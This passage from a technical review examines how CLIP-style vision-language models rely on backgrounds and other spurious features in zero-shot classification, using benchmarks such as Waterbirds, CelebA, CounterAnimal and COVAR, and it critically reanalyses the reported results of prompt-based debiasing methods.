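| DollarStreet (household objects worldwide) | 51.5 | 52.7 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| GeoDE (objects from several world regions) | 90.2 | 91.8 | 70.0 | 74.6 |

The gains are larger in the worst subgroups but still modest. On GeoDE, WaffleCLIP, which averages prompts with random words added, reached 74.4% in the worst fifth, so part of the gain there may not come from the attributes' meaning. On DollarStreet, it scored only 10.7%, so the attributes seem to matter there.

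Lowering k from a full average at first improves both overall and worst-class accuracy. Below a certain point, worst-class accuracy keeps improving but overall accuracy falls, because a single misleading match can then determine the prediction.

Moayeri and colleagues did not test Waterbirds, and two features of their method could cause problems there. The language model lists typical backgrounds, which would put water back into the prompts for waterbirds. There are also roughly three landbird species for every waterbird species, judging by the pictures. If each class's score were its single best match and the errors were independent, the best of 150 landbird names would score about 0.4 standard deviations of the error higher than the best of 50 equally good waterbird names, which would favour "landbird" on any background.

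### Averaging many templates

Testers usually reduce the effect of any one template by averaging over many. They insert the class name into each template, embed the resulting prompts, scale the embeddings to length 1, average them and rescale the result. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) does this with 40 templates for its zero-shot baseline on Waterbirds. Many papers use a stock set of 80, which includes "a bad photo of a ...", "a tattoo of a ..." and "the origami ...".

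Averaging over templates reduces the part of the embedding that varies between them (r in the formula above). It can't remove leakage from the class name, because the word "waterbird" appears in every prompt. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) also averages over prompts that add a background word, which the next section covers.

*SAGE* compares three template choices on Waterbirds: the fixed template "an image of ...", the average of all 80 templates, and one template chosen at random. The results for the random template are averages of three runs.

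| Worst group on Waterbirds (%) | Fixed template | All 80 averaged | One at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 41.0 | 48.4 | 45.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.5 | 23.5 | 34.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.6 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| ALIGN | 50.0 | 46.1 | 46.6 |
| AltCLIP | 37.2 | 29.6 | 34.1 |
| Mean | 36.7 | 36.2 | 40.1 |

Averaging all 80 templates helps two of the five models and hurts the other three. It also does worse than a random template for four of the five, which should not happen if averaging reliably cancelled the errors. On CelebA, the mean over the five models was 73.2% with all 80 templates and 74.9% with a random one.

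Average accuracy is misleading here. With ViT-B/32, averaging the templates raised average accuracy from 80.4% to 92.7%, while worst-group accuracy fell by four points. *SAGE* probably weighted the groups by their training counts, since a plain test average could be at most 91.5% with that worst-group accuracy.

Averaging over templates matters less when comparing many models. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated their 194-model study with the 80 templates, the overall trends stayed the same.

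### Choosing a template for each picture

*SAGE* proposes selecting templates instead of averaging them all. Its argument concerns a feature that the prompt doesn't mention, such as a land background, with text embedding u_s. Take a waterbird on land with image embedding v, and let u₁ and u₂ be the embeddings of "landbird" and "waterbird". If the model strongly associates "landbird" with land, p(u_s | u₁) is close to 1, and the paper derives

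$$\frac{p(u_1\mid v)}{p(u_2\mid v)}\approx\frac{p(u_s\mid u_1)\,p(u_1)}{p(u_2\mid v)}>1$$

The model therefore favours "landbird", which is wrong. *SAGE* then argues that a biased prompt leaves the two classes with similar probabilities, while a less biased one pushes them apart. It uses the distance between the classes to choose a template, in four steps:

1. Put the class names into each of the 80 templates and embed the results.
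2. For each picture and template, subtract the lowest class similarity from the highest. The result is the separation score.
3. Keep the K templates with the highest scores. The default is K = 1.
4. Average the class similarities over those templates and predict the class with the highest average.

The method needs no training, no group labels and no description of the spurious attribute. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, the paper tests it on PACS, which shows objects in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS, which combines pictures from four datasets.

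| Worst group, mean of five backbones (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 36.7 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 23.0 |
| RoboShot | 41.5 | 79.5 | 78.0 | 30.1 |
| TIE\* | 38.4 | 69.8 | 77.2 | 31.7 |
| SAGE | 44.9 | 80.6 | 81.9 | 33.8 |

Worst-group accuracy rose in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was ALIGN on Waterbirds, where it fell from 50.0% to 47.0%. The largest gain was 20.2 points, for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds.

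The fixed prompts are not always a fair baseline for *SAGE*. On PACS and VLCS they were bare class names, so some of SAGE's gain may come from having a template at all. On CelebA they used "dark hair" and "blond hair", while the paper lists the class labels as "not blond" and "blond". If SAGE's templates used those labels, the class names differed as well as the templates. A random template is a better baseline, and SAGE beats it by 4.8 points on Waterbirds and 5.7 on CelebA.

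### Does a large separation mean less reliance on the background?

A large separation doesn't necessarily mean that a prompt is less biased, and the derivation in *SAGE* suggests the opposite. Its inequality relies on the assumption that p(u₂ | v) is close to 0. The wrong class then wins by a wide margin, so a strongly biased prompt would give a large separation.

With two classes, the separation score is the absolute value of the classifier's score, |v · (u₁ − u₂)|. SAGE therefore picks the template with the largest absolute score, whether or not its answer is correct. Three invented templates illustrate this, with positive scores meaning "waterbird" and negative scores meaning "landbird".

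| What the template responds to | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bird only | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| The bird, and the background three times as strongly | +4 | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| The bird, with a strong preference for "waterbird" | +4 | +4 | +2 | +2 |

Only the first template labels every group correctly, but it has the smallest separation in every column, so SAGE would never select it over either of the others.

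Real templates may behave better than these. If they differ mainly in how clearly they distinguish the birds, a larger separation suggests higher worst-group accuracy. *SAGE* offers some evidence for this on CelebA, where templates with higher separation scores tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on all five backbones.

A shift in the threshold could produce the same correlation. As shown earlier, most of CLIP's errors on CelebA are non-blond people labelled blond. Non-blond is also by far the larger class, so a template that leans towards it raises the separation for most pictures and corrects many of these errors without changing how CLIP uses gender. On Waterbirds, leaning towards the larger class would increase the errors on waterbirds, but *SAGE* did not report the correlation there. Its ResNet-50 results do suggest that the link is weak on Waterbirds, since choosing the template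 by separation gave 41.3%, below both the random template (45.8%) and the average of all 80 templates (48.4%).

The method can choose a different template for each picture, but *SAGE* notes that one template dominates within each dataset. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, it was "a bright photo of a ...". The paper suggests that a neutral word such as "bright" may direct attention to the bird. But if nearly every picture gets the same template, the method does little more than replace one fixed classifier with another, and the new one could simply have a better threshold.

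### A different attribute or a moved threshold?

Comparing accuracy in all four groups before and after a change of wording would usually show whether the change reduced CLIP's reliance on the background or only moved the decision threshold, as it did when Balasubramanian and colleagues removed location components from the encoder. Less reliance on the background raises accuracy in both groups whose background conflicts with their class, while a moved threshold raises it in only one of them.

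*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports all four accuracies for several of CLIP's Vision Transformers, enough to estimate how much the threshold alone could achieve. The last three rows for the two models below come from the same normal-distribution formula as before.

| Accuracy on Waterbirds (%) | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
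| Landbirds on land | 88.5 | 96.3 |
| Landbirds on water | 34.6 | 71.7 |
| Waterbirds on land | 59.0 | 41.3 |
| Waterbirds on water | 94.4 | 68.9 |
| Background shift (standard deviations) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Class preference (standard deviations) | 0.3 towards "waterbird" | 0.5 towards "landbird" |
| Worst group with the best threshold, estimated | 47 | 57 |

A prompt that only moved the threshold could raise worst-group accuracy by about 12 points for the first model and 16 for the second. For ViT-L/14@336px, the earlier estimate was a rise from 34% to 67%. A better threshold could easily account for the rise from 27.6% to 47.8% that *SAGE* reports for the closely related ViT-L/14. *SAGE* doesn't report the four group accuracies, so its gains don't show that CLIP relied less on the background. The same applies to the differences between fixed, averaged and random templates, and between the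 hair-colour prompts.

Two other results are harder to explain by a threshold. Moayeri and colleagues measured average precision, which depends only on how a text ranks the pictures, not on a threshold. Adding "molten" to "cake" raised it by more than 40 points for molten cakes, so the extra word changed which visual features counted. The habitat experiment covered 200 species on CUB, and moving a single threshold is unlikely to explain the gains with all three sets of descriptions. CLIP probably used the scenery that the text described, which a prompt for Waterbirds needs to prevent.

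## Does it help to mention the background or gender in the prompt?

Mentioning the background or gender helps some models and badly harms others. When Lu and colleagues added the background to the bird prompts, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 14 points for one CLIP backbone and fell by 21 for another. A method that first infers the background and then compares the birds has produced better results, but some of the evidence for it comes from just 56 pictures.

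### Group prompts

A group prompt names both the class and the spurious attribute. For Waterbirds, Lu and colleagues wrote four of them, such as "a photo of a waterbird with a land background". The best-matching prompt decides the class, and the tester ignores the background that it names:

$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{y}\ \max_{a}\ \cos\big(\phi_I(x),\ \phi_T(t_{y,a})\big)$$

Here t_{y,a} is the prompt for class y with attribute a. A waterbird on land counts as correct if either waterbird prompt scores highest. The CLIP results below come from Lu's paper, and the ALIGN and AltCLIP results come from *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*.

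| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds: class only | Waterbirds: group prompts | CelebA: class only | CelebA: group prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 41.4 | 43.5 | 78.9 | 74.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 31.9 | 10.4 | 73.4 | 68.9 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 35.4 | 49.8 | 69.7 | 70.6 |
| ALIGN | 50.3 | 5.8 | 77.2 | 67.4 |
| AltCLIP | 35.8 | 29.4 | 79.7 | 79.0 |

Group prompts lowered worst-group accuracy in seven of the ten cases. For ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, both papers report 43.5% with group prompts, but the class-only score is 41.4% in Lu's paper and 27.9% in the other, so the gain is either about 2 or about 16 points.

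A shift in the decision threshold can't explain the drop in worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14. Its 10.44% equals 67 correct out of 642 waterbirds. Answering "landbird" more often could lower waterbird accuracy that far, but it would also raise accuracy on landbirds. If Lu's averages count each test picture once, landbird accuracy instead fell from at least 88% to at most 70%. A stronger influence of the background would explain both drops. ALIGN's worst group is one of landbirds, since its 5.81% equals 131 correct out of 2,255 landbirds and doesn't match any whole number of correct answers in a waterbird group.

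### How the background can outweigh the bird

CLIP can misclassify an image even when one of the four group prompts describes both the bird and the background correctly. For a landbird on water, "a waterbird with a water background" can score higher than "a landbird with a water background".

An example in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* helps to show why. It uses two invented coordinates, the first running from land (negative) to water (positive) and the second from landbird (negative) to waterbird (positive). A picture of a landbird on water is at (0.7, −0.3). The prompt "waterbird" is at (0.4, 0.6) and "landbird" is at (−0.4, −0.6), so each class name is also partly associated with a background. The picture scores 0.10 for "waterbird" and −0.10 for "landbird", so the model misclassifies the landbird as a waterbird.

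Now suppose that naming a background moves a prompt by 0.6 along the first coordinate:

| Prompt | Position | Score | Score with prompts scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, water background | (1.0, 0.6) | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Landbird, water background | (0.2, −0.6) | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Waterbird, land background | (−0.2, 0.6) | −0.32 | −0.51 |
| Landbird, land background | (−1.0, −0.6) | −0.52 | −0.45 |

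In the first row, the match on water contributes 0.70 and the wrong bird subtracts only 0.18. In the second row, the right bird contributes 0.18 but the water contributes only 0.14, because the "land" in "landbird" cancels most of the water in the background phrase. The wrong prompt therefore scores 0.20 higher, the same margin as without the background phrases. If the text encoder added the parts of a prompt together, naming the background would not change this margin before scaling.

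CLIP does scale its embeddings to length 1, and in this example the scaling corrects the error. Something similar may happen with ResNet-50. For group prompts to do harm, the encoder must combine the words in a way that scaling doesn't correct. *PerceptionCLIP* cites earlier work suggesting that CLIP treats a text much like a bag of words, with little regard for how they relate. "A landbird with a water background" and "a waterbird with a land background" would then be almost the same prompt. Both would mix land and water, so "a waterbird with a water background" would better match any picture full of water. This could explain the collapse of ViT-L/14, but none of these papers tested it.

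### Four kinds of prompt

Setlur and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt on the same CLIP model. Their paper calls the spurious attribute a confounder.

| Worst group / average (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Class only | 59.4 / 92.0 | 77.7 / 81.1 |
| Class, with an instruction to ignore the attribute | 61.4 / 92.6 | 86.7 / 90.3 |
| Class and attribute | 57.4 / 88.2 | 78.5 / 83.1 |
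| Attribute only | 90.6 / 96.3 | 95.0 / 99.2 |

The last row shows how accurately CLIP classifies the background or the person's gender. Its accuracy is high in every group, including those in which it often gets the bird wrong. Setlur and colleagues used CLIP to label the attribute in the training pictures, then trained a classifier to minimise the worst group's loss. Worst-group accuracy was 91.1% on Waterbirds and 88.1% on CelebA, within three points of what the same training achieved with human labels for the attribute.

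They conclude that describing the attribute doesn't help classify the bird itself. The Waterbirds results fit that conclusion. If the worst group was still a landbird group, the model classified about 45 more of its 2,255 pictures correctly when told to ignore the background, and 45 fewer when the prompt named both bird and background. The third row may also understate the model's accuracy on birds. The paper describes these prompts as predicting the class and attribute jointly, but doesn't specify whether an answer had to get both right.

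On CelebA, the instruction to ignore gender raised worst-group accuracy by 9.0 points, although Setlur and colleagues write that such instructions had no substantive effect. Their conclusion describes the mean change over all four tasks, a gain of only 1.5 points, better than it describes CelebA. Two of the four tasks used language models, and on one of them, detecting toxic comments in the CivilComments dataset, the instruction lowered worst-group accuracy by 6.4 points.

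### Can CLIP ignore something on request?

CLIP has no mechanism for following instructions. An instruction added to both class prompts works like any other template, so it can change a prediction only through its interaction with the class names.

A negated prompt such as "ignore the background" is even less likely to have the intended effect. It still contains the word "background", and, as with "non-blond", CLIP's training data probably included few captions that would teach it to discount the word. This is an inference from how CLIP was trained, since none of the experiments here measured how it represents such phrases.

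For Waterbirds, Setlur's appendix lists "This is the image of a waterbird in front of forest" among the prompts that name both the type of bird and the background, and "Bird in front of water" among those that name only the background. It contains no image prompts with an instruction to ignore anything, and no CelebA prompts. A diagram elsewhere in the paper includes the sentence "Do not pay attention to the background", but doesn't show that CLIP received it.

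The appendix does give the wording for CivilComments, which makes that comparison hard to interpret. The ordinary prompt already includes "ignoring references to religion, race, and gender". The "ignore" version keeps those words and adds a sentence telling the language model that it is not biased by such references. The 6.4-point drop is therefore the effect of the added sentence, since both prompts include the instruction to ignore these references.

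On CelebA, a shift in the cutoff between blond and non-blond could explain the gain. Average accuracy rose by 9.2 points along with worst-group accuracy. Given the mix of hair colours in the test split, non-blond people whom CLIP labelled blond fell from at least 15% of all pictures to at most 10%. A prompt that shifted CLIP's predictions towards dark hair would have this effect even if gender influenced them as much as before. The worst-group gain was not among blond men, the rarest combination, because no whole number of correct answers out of the 180 in that split gives either worst-group figure.

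A useful control would be a sentence of the same length with no relevant meaning, or one with the opposite meaning, such as "pay attention to gender". *PerceptionCLIP* includes a similar control on ImageNet, a standard set of pictures of everyday objects. The experiment altered the pictures in 13 ways, such as turning them upside down, and added a description of the alteration to every class prompt. Correct descriptions raised accuracy by 1.2 points on average. Wrong descriptions and strings of random characters each raised it by 0.6, so half of the gain did not require a correct description.

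### Inferring the attribute first

*PerceptionCLIP* proposes a method that uses CLIP's ability to recognise the background. It classifies a picture in four steps:

1. Write a prompt for every combination of class y and attribute value z, such as "a photo of a waterbird, on land", and compute its similarity s(y, z) to the picture. If a value has several descriptions, average their embeddings.
2. Estimate the probability of each attribute value.
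3. For each value, compare only the prompts that contain it, which gives the probability of each class on that background.
4. Average these class probabilities, weighting each background by its probability from step 2.

The formulas for steps 2 to 4 are

$$\hat{p}(z\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{y}e^{s(y,z)/\tau}}{\sum_{y}\sum_{z'}e^{s(y,z')/\tau}},\qquad p(y\mid x,z)=\frac{e^{s(y,z)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{s(y',z)}}$$

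$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}p(y\mid x,z)\,\hat{p}(z\mid x)$$

The temperature τ controls how much weight the method gives the inferred attribute. Values above 1 make the background probabilities more equal. A second version of step 2 leaves out the classes and uses prompts such as "a photo of an object, on land".

The difference from group prompts lies in which prompts compete. With group prompts, all four compete at once. Conditioning on the background means that "waterbird, on land" competes only with "landbird, on land". The scores below are invented for a picture of a waterbird on land:

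| Invented score | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Landbird | 4.8 | 5.2 |

With group prompts, "landbird, on water" has the highest score, 5.2, so the answer is "landbird". "Waterbird" has a probability of 0.55 among the land prompts and 0.10 among the water prompts. If the prompts that don't mention a bird give land a probability of 0.95, the total probability of "waterbird" is 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.53, and the answer changes to "waterbird".

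Conditioning can't correct every error of this kind. If "landbird, on land" scores highest of the four prompts, it also scores highest among the land prompts, so conditioning on land still gives "landbird". When the method assigns the correct background a probability of 1, its answer differs from the group prompts' answer only for pictures whose best-matching prompt names the wrong background.

The two approaches are nearly the same when τ is 1 and step 2 uses the prompts that include the classes. The sums in the two fractions then cancel, so the method picks the class with the largest total of e^{s(y,z)} over all backgrounds, which is a softer version of taking the best prompt. In the example, "landbird" would win again, by 303 to 168.

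Unlike ordinary class prompts, conditioned prompts come in a separate pair for each background, so each background has its own threshold. This could offset the background's effect on the prediction if adding "on land" to both prompts moves the threshold towards "landbird", making "waterbird" easier to predict. The formulas don't guarantee that the threshold will move in that direction or by the right amount.

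Saliency maps offer some support for the method. With ViT-B/32 on the Waterbirds test split, the bird's share of the average saliency rose from 62.8% to 66.3% when the prompts named the correct background. It was 62.6% with the wrong background and 62.3% with random characters. The increase is small, but unlike in the ImageNet experiment, only the correct description produced it.

### How much did the gap shrink?

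With ViT-L/14, *PerceptionCLIP* reports reducing the gap by 19 points on Waterbirds and 7 on CelebA. The Waterbirds result requires more backgrounds than the two that define the groups. The longer list adds nine, including "in forest", "on beach" and "on a branch".

| Waterbirds: worst group / average (%) | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class only | 16.1 / 90.5 | 47.3 / 87.3 | 26.8 / 87.3 | 44.6 / 90.6 |
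| "On land", "on water" | 16.1 / 88.8 | 66.1 / 89.8 | 16.1 / 83.0 | 44.9 / 86.4 |
| Longer list | 35.7 / 90.3 | 60.3 / 78.6 | 41.1 / 85.8 | 61.1 / 87.7 |

With only "on land" and "on water", worst-group accuracy rose substantially for ViT-B/32, hardly changed for ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14, and fell by 10.7 points for ViT-B/16. The longer list gave higher worst-group accuracy than the class-only prompts for all four backbones.

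These figures come from the training split, where only 56 waterbirds appear on land. The recurring 16.1% is 9 of those 56 birds. Each bird changes the group's accuracy by 1.8 points, and the 95% margin of error around 45% is about 13 points either way. The experiments used temperatures of 1, 3, 5 and 10, and the reported scores are for the one that worked best on the same dataset, which makes them somewhat optimistic.

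For ViT-L/14, the longer list probably offset some of the background's influence. With class-only prompts, the worst group was waterbirds on land, with 25 of 56 correct. With the longer list, worst-group accuracy was 61.12%, which matches 646 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water. Waterbirds on land must therefore have done better, with at least 35 of 56 correct. Moving one threshold common to both groups would be unlikely to reverse their order.

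On CelebA, the gap shrank partly because average accuracy fell. The 7-point cut for ViT-L/14 required adding age and race to the prompts as well as gender. Worst-group accuracy rose 3.5 points and average accuracy fell 3.9. With gender alone, the gap shrank from 9.6 to 6.0 points, but only because average accuracy fell more than worst-group accuracy, which dropped from 77.4% to 74.3%.

Lu and colleagues reran the method as a baseline for their own method. The table compares their worst-group accuracies with the original results for the fullest set of attributes on each dataset.

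| Worst group (%) | Waterbirds: original | Waterbirds: rerun | CelebA: original | CelebA: rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.7 | 48.2 | 82.5 | 80.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 61.1 | 54.1 | 80.8 | 78.7 |

Four of the six results are weaker in the rerun, including both for ViT-L/14. That backbone's gap on Waterbirds was 32.6 points in the rerun, compared with 26.6 in the original paper. The rerun gap is still 19 points smaller than the gap in Lu's class-only baseline.

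However, that comparison probably mixes two splits. Lu's accuracies of 54.12% and 48.21% are impossible for the test groups, which have 642 or 2,255 pictures. They equal 572 of 1,057 and 27 of 56, and the training split has groups of 1,057 and 56 pictures. The class-only baseline of 31.9% fits the test split but not the training split. The original paper reports 44.6% for class-only prompts on the training split, and against that baseline the rerun's gain for ViT-L/14 shrinks from 22 points to 9.5.

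The wording of the background matters as much as whether the prompt mentions it. In the rerun with ViT-B/32, "a photo with a spurious feature, water" and its land counterpart gave a worst-group accuracy of 46.2%, compared with the 59.8% for full phrases and 23.4% for bare background names mentioned earlier.

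## Does the gap appear in natural photographs, medical scans and satellite images?

CLIP is also less accurate on unedited photographs of animals against unusual backgrounds. In the main test, the accuracy of OpenAI's models drops by 13 to 24 points, but researchers disagree about how much of the drop the background causes. The published zero-shot gaps for skin lesions, chest X-rays and satellite images are weaker evidence of a shortcut because of how the groups are defined and how few images they may contain.

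Waterbirds alone can't show whether the gap appears in unedited images, because its pictures are composites. A pasted bird may have the wrong lighting, size or edges for its scene, and CLIP has probably seen few such pictures. Unedited photographs avoid this problem but don't isolate the effect of the background. The polar bears photographed on grass are not the ones photographed on snow, so the animals may differ too.

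### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set called CounterAnimal in four steps:

1. They took animal names from ImageNet's list of 1,000 classes and collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist.
2. They removed mislabelled, damaged and ambiguous photographs, and those in which the animal was largely hidden or did not fill most of the picture.
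3. They labelled the background of each photograph by hand, choosing from 14 types such as water, snow, grass, sky and road.
4. They measured zero-shot accuracy on each background with one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the public dataset LAION-400M. They kept the animals whose accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

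The result covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. Another version of the paper calls these groups "common" and "counter". The latest version's "easy" and "hard" describe them better, because the split is based on the model's accuracy, not on how often each background occurs.

The model must choose among all 1,000 ImageNet names, using the prompt "A photo of ...". The drop is accuracy on the easy groups minus accuracy on the hard groups, with every animal counting equally. For the model that chose the groups, accuracy falls from 67.1% to 37.0%, a drop of 30.2 points. It recognises 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 does better on the same polar bears, with 100% on snow and 93.6% on grass. (The paper prints that drop as 16.36 points, but the two accuracies differ by 6.36.)

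This drop differs from the gap between average and worst-group accuracy used for Waterbirds. The lowest accuracy among the 90 groups would be a poor measure of background reliance here. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has its lowest accuracy, 0.45%, on echidnas in front of trees, but it recognises only 15.2% of echidnas even on their easy background.

### Would different groups give a different answer?

Wang and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. These classifiers lost less accuracy than CLIP models with the same type of backbone, so the researchers concluded that the classifiers are more robust to the correlations in CounterAnimal. However, the classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on exactly the 1,000 classes in the test.

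Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to choose the groups, and a test built from one model's mistakes will make similar models look bad. They defend the choice by saying that they needed a CLIP model to find correlations that CLIP had learned, and that the drop also appears in CLIP models with other backbones and training data. They also report results on a counterpart called CounterAnimal-I. Judging by its name and results, they chose its groups with an ImageNet-trained model, probably the ResNet-50, which has the largest drop there.

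| Drop from easy to hard (points) | CounterAnimal: OpenAI's CLIP | CounterAnimal: ImageNet-trained | CounterAnimal-I: OpenAI's CLIP | CounterAnimal-I: ImageNet-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 19.1 | 13.6 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 23.5 | 15.5 | 19.8 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 18.4 |
| Mean | 20.6 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 23.0 |

The second set answers half of the objection. OpenAI's models drop by about 19 points even on groups apparently chosen without CLIP, so the selection did not create the effect. But the comparison with ImageNet-trained models reverses for all four backbones, so CounterAnimal can't show that CLIP relies more on backgrounds than those models do. *From What to How* found the opposite on ImageNet classes, where CLIP was better than linear classifiers at distinguishing a class from pictures that share only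 a spurious cue with it.

Selection exaggerates the drop for the model used to do the selecting. That model drops by 30 points, while three other ViT-B/32 models, trained on different data, drop by 22 to 24. When Wang and colleagues replaced the single prompt with OpenAI's 80 templates, the selecting model's drop shrank to 23.5 points. They concluded that the selection procedure had mainly overfitted to the prompt.

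The gap between the best and worst backgrounds also includes chance differences. With about 145 photographs per group on average and an accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone would make the best and worst of four equally difficult backgrounds differ by eight or nine points, more than the five-point threshold. New photographs of the same animals on the same backgrounds would correct for this. Testing more models on the same photographs doesn't fully correct for it, because a photograph that is hard for one model is often hard for others.

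Web data offer some independent support for the split between easy and hard backgrounds. Wang and colleagues used Have I Been Trained, a tool that searches public training data, to count how often animals appeared on each. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. Polar bears, for example, appeared 17 times on snow and once on grass. The counts are small, and if the tool ranks pictures by their CLIP similarity to the search term, its results will overrepresent typical scenes.

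### A shortcut or a harder picture?

A group can have low accuracy because its background favours a wrong answer or because its animals are harder to recognise. Comparing several classes on the same backgrounds can distinguish these causes. A background that only makes animals hard to see lowers accuracy for every class, while one that the model uses as a shortcut raises accuracy for animals that usually appear there and lowers it for the others.

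Water is the easy background for black swans and the hard one for ostriches, which fits a shortcut. The clearest case is a pair of similar birds that *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* also uses, to test trained classifiers. These are the accuracies of OpenAI's ViT-B/32:

| Accuracy (%) | On snow | On grass |
|---|---|---|
| Ptarmigan | 89.5 | 53.3 |
| Prairie chicken | 32.2 | 60.6 |

CLIP classifies ptarmigans much more accurately on snow than on grass, so snow isn't simply a difficult background. But part of this difference may come from the birds' plumage, which is white in winter and mostly brown in summer. Arctic foxes, another of the 45 animals, also change color with the seasons. Prairie chickens stay brown all year, so their 28-point drop on snow is better evidence for a shortcut.

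With only two classes, accuracy below 50% also suggests that something is pulling answers towards the wrong class, since pictures that are merely hard should push accuracy towards 50%. In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs and was right for only about 42% of spiders on a beach. The sand may have pulled its answers towards "crab", but a general preference for that class could also explain the result.

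*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on ImageNet and measured how much accuracy fell in each class when the usual spurious cues were missing. On average, these class-by-class gaps had a correlation of 0.69 between two diverse models. The models may have learned the same shortcuts, or the pictures without the usual cues may be harder for any model, and the correlation can't distinguish these two causes.

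### Where do the errors come from?

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) argues that the background causes few of the errors on CounterAnimal. Its method groups a picture's patches into clusters with similar embeddings. It then hides one cluster at a time from the token that summarises the picture and measures how far the similarity to the prompt falls. The clusters that cause the largest falls when hidden are those that supported the answer. If they overlap mainly with the background, the method counts a wrong answer as background-driven.

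CLIP's ViT-B/16 mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.23% of the errors in the easy set and 7.26% in the hard set. Most errors, 60.4% overall, were confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar labelled as a cheetah. These percentages must be shares of the errors, not of all photographs, because 60.4% exceeds the model's error rate on either set. Background-driven errors therefore affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, which explains only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point drop in accuracy.

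Results from Wang and colleagues also suggest that the models confuse similar animals. If an answer counts as correct whenever the right name is among the model's top five guesses, the drop shrinks from 15.1 points to 2.9 for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and from 23.5 to 10.0 for its ViT-B/32.

However, the background can affect whether CLIP confuses similar animals. Suppose a polar bear looks slightly more like a brown bear in a photograph. On snow, the background may raise the score for "polar bear" enough to correct the answer. On grass it does not, so the model answers "brown bear", and the map of important regions highlights the bear. Agarwal and colleagues would count this as a foreground error, although the change of background caused it. They do show that a correct answer can depend on the background, giving the example of a water ouzel that CLIP recognises from the surrounding water. A full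 account of the drop would have to include such correct answers as well as the errors.

Their figures show that a drop in accuracy does not directly measure reliance on the background. Pose may also contribute. The hard background for flamingos is sky, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the different poses in the two groups may explain the errors. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that reliance on backgrounds can't be the only cause of CLIP models' accuracy drops on CounterAnimal.

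### Changing only the background

To separate these causes, Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark called COVAR. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including animals, airships and locomotives. An image-editing model, Emu2, placed each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. This gave 33,000 pictures. Eleven further variations of each, including changes in size, viewpoint and rotation, brought the total to 396,000.

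The 18 models tested, including OpenAI's CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2, had accuracies from 47.9% to 65.2% on the pictures with changed backgrounds. CLIP's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on these pictures than on the original photographs. Three classes lost little or nothing, while three others lost more than 50 points.

The 23.8-point drop includes any accuracy lost to the editing itself, because it is measured against unedited pictures. Editing each object back into its usual setting and measuring the drop from there would control for this. COVAR controls the background better than CounterAnimal, but it brings back the problem of artificial pictures.

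The background caused 15.6% of this model's errors on the edited pictures and 6.7% on CounterAnimal. Across the 18 models, the share ranged from 14.0% to 36.0%, and for all but one of them, confusion between similar classes caused more errors than the background did.

Changing the object's size made the background matter more. With ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of background-driven errors rose to 33.9%. CounterAnimal includes only photographs in which the animal fills most of the picture, so it may understate the background's effect in ordinary wildlife photographs.

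### Skin lesions, chest X-rays and satellite images

Lu and colleagues also report zero-shot baselines for three specialised datasets. They used BiomedCLIP, which was trained on 15 million scientific image-text pairs, for the two medical tasks, and CLIP's ViT-L/14 for the satellite images.

| Dataset | Classes | Attribute | Groups | Worst group (%) | Average (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
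| ISIC (skin lesions) | Benign, malignant | Colour patch in the picture | 3 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 28.0 |
| COVID-19 (chest X-rays) | Pneumonia, no pneumonia | Patient's gender | 4 | 44.8 | 61.8 | 17.0 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 62 types of site | World region | 5 | 18.1 | 26.0 | 8.0 |

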